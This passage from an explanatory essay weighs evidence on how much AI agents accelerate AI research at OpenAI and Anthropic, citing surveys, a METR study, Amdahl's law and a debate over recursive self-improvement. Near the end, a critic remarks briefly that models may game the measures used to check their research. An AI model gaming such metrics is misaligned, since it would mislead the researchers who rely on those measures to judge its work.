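OpenAI also asked researchers, less directly, what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. If staff and computing power contribute equally and ρ is close to zero, those losses would cut research output by 16% and 23%, respectively. The agents would then be worth a gain of roughly 20–30% in output. The answers are hypothetical, but they suggest that even enthusiastic users don't value agents as if they multiplied the whole team's progress by ten.

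The most thorough evidence on overall progress is METR's investigation of Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. According to Infobae, it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. On these figures, progress without AI's contribution would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI sped it up by a factor of about 1.7.

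A twelvefold gain for individuals and a 1.7-fold gain for the company can both be true. If AI makes part of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, total progress becomes 1.7 times as fast when that part is about 44% of the work. Even if AI did that part instantly, the gain would be only 1.8-fold. Programmers know this relationship as Amdahl's law. The employees' estimates may also be exaggerated, but Amdahl's law could explain the gap even if they are accurate.

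People still disagree about how much of the faster progress is due to AI. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The result surprised some forecasters. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi.

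The gap between activity and output is even wider at OpenAI. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that agents' working time per researcher rose 11-fold, to 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day. Yet OpenAI's capability index has risen only about 17% faster since August 2025 than Epoch AI's index has since late 2024. Researchers still credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some pretraining researchers had developed ideas with an agent.

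Another of OpenAI's output measures, the published pretraining loss of its models, fits a recent acceleration better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell a great deal by GPT-6.2. But larger training runs could lower the loss this much without any help from AI. Ord also suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little text to test the models on.

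None of these figures measures r. In Jones's formula, a one-time doubling of research input doubles the pace of progress if λ is 1, whatever the value of r. The pace then gradually falls as discoveries get harder, unless the input keeps growing. Progress can also accelerate for years while AI takes over a rising share of the work, then slow down once AI does all of it. A doubled pace at Anthropic is therefore good evidence that the feedback loop exists, but it barely helps determine whether the loop can sustain itself.

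Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind disagreed over the same gap in the evidence in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026). Both took the central question to be whether AI could find enough improvements on roughly fixed chips and data to make, say, ten years of progress in six months. Erdil considers the evidence too thin and puts the chance of such an explosion within three years at 10–20%. His median for the automation of all work is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion within three years above 50% and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

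Patel leans toward the faster view. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he argues that software can check results in AI research, as it can in mathematics. It can measure, for example, a model's error on text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters a new video game. Improvements found this way also tend to be general. Researchers built the Transformer for translation, for instance, and it also worked for images. One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that defining a measure which models can't game is most of the work. The results so far partly support her objection, because agents do best on work that is easy to check, and OpenAI's researchers still consider themselves better at judging which ideas deserve an experiment, though one of them had no confidence that this advantage would last.
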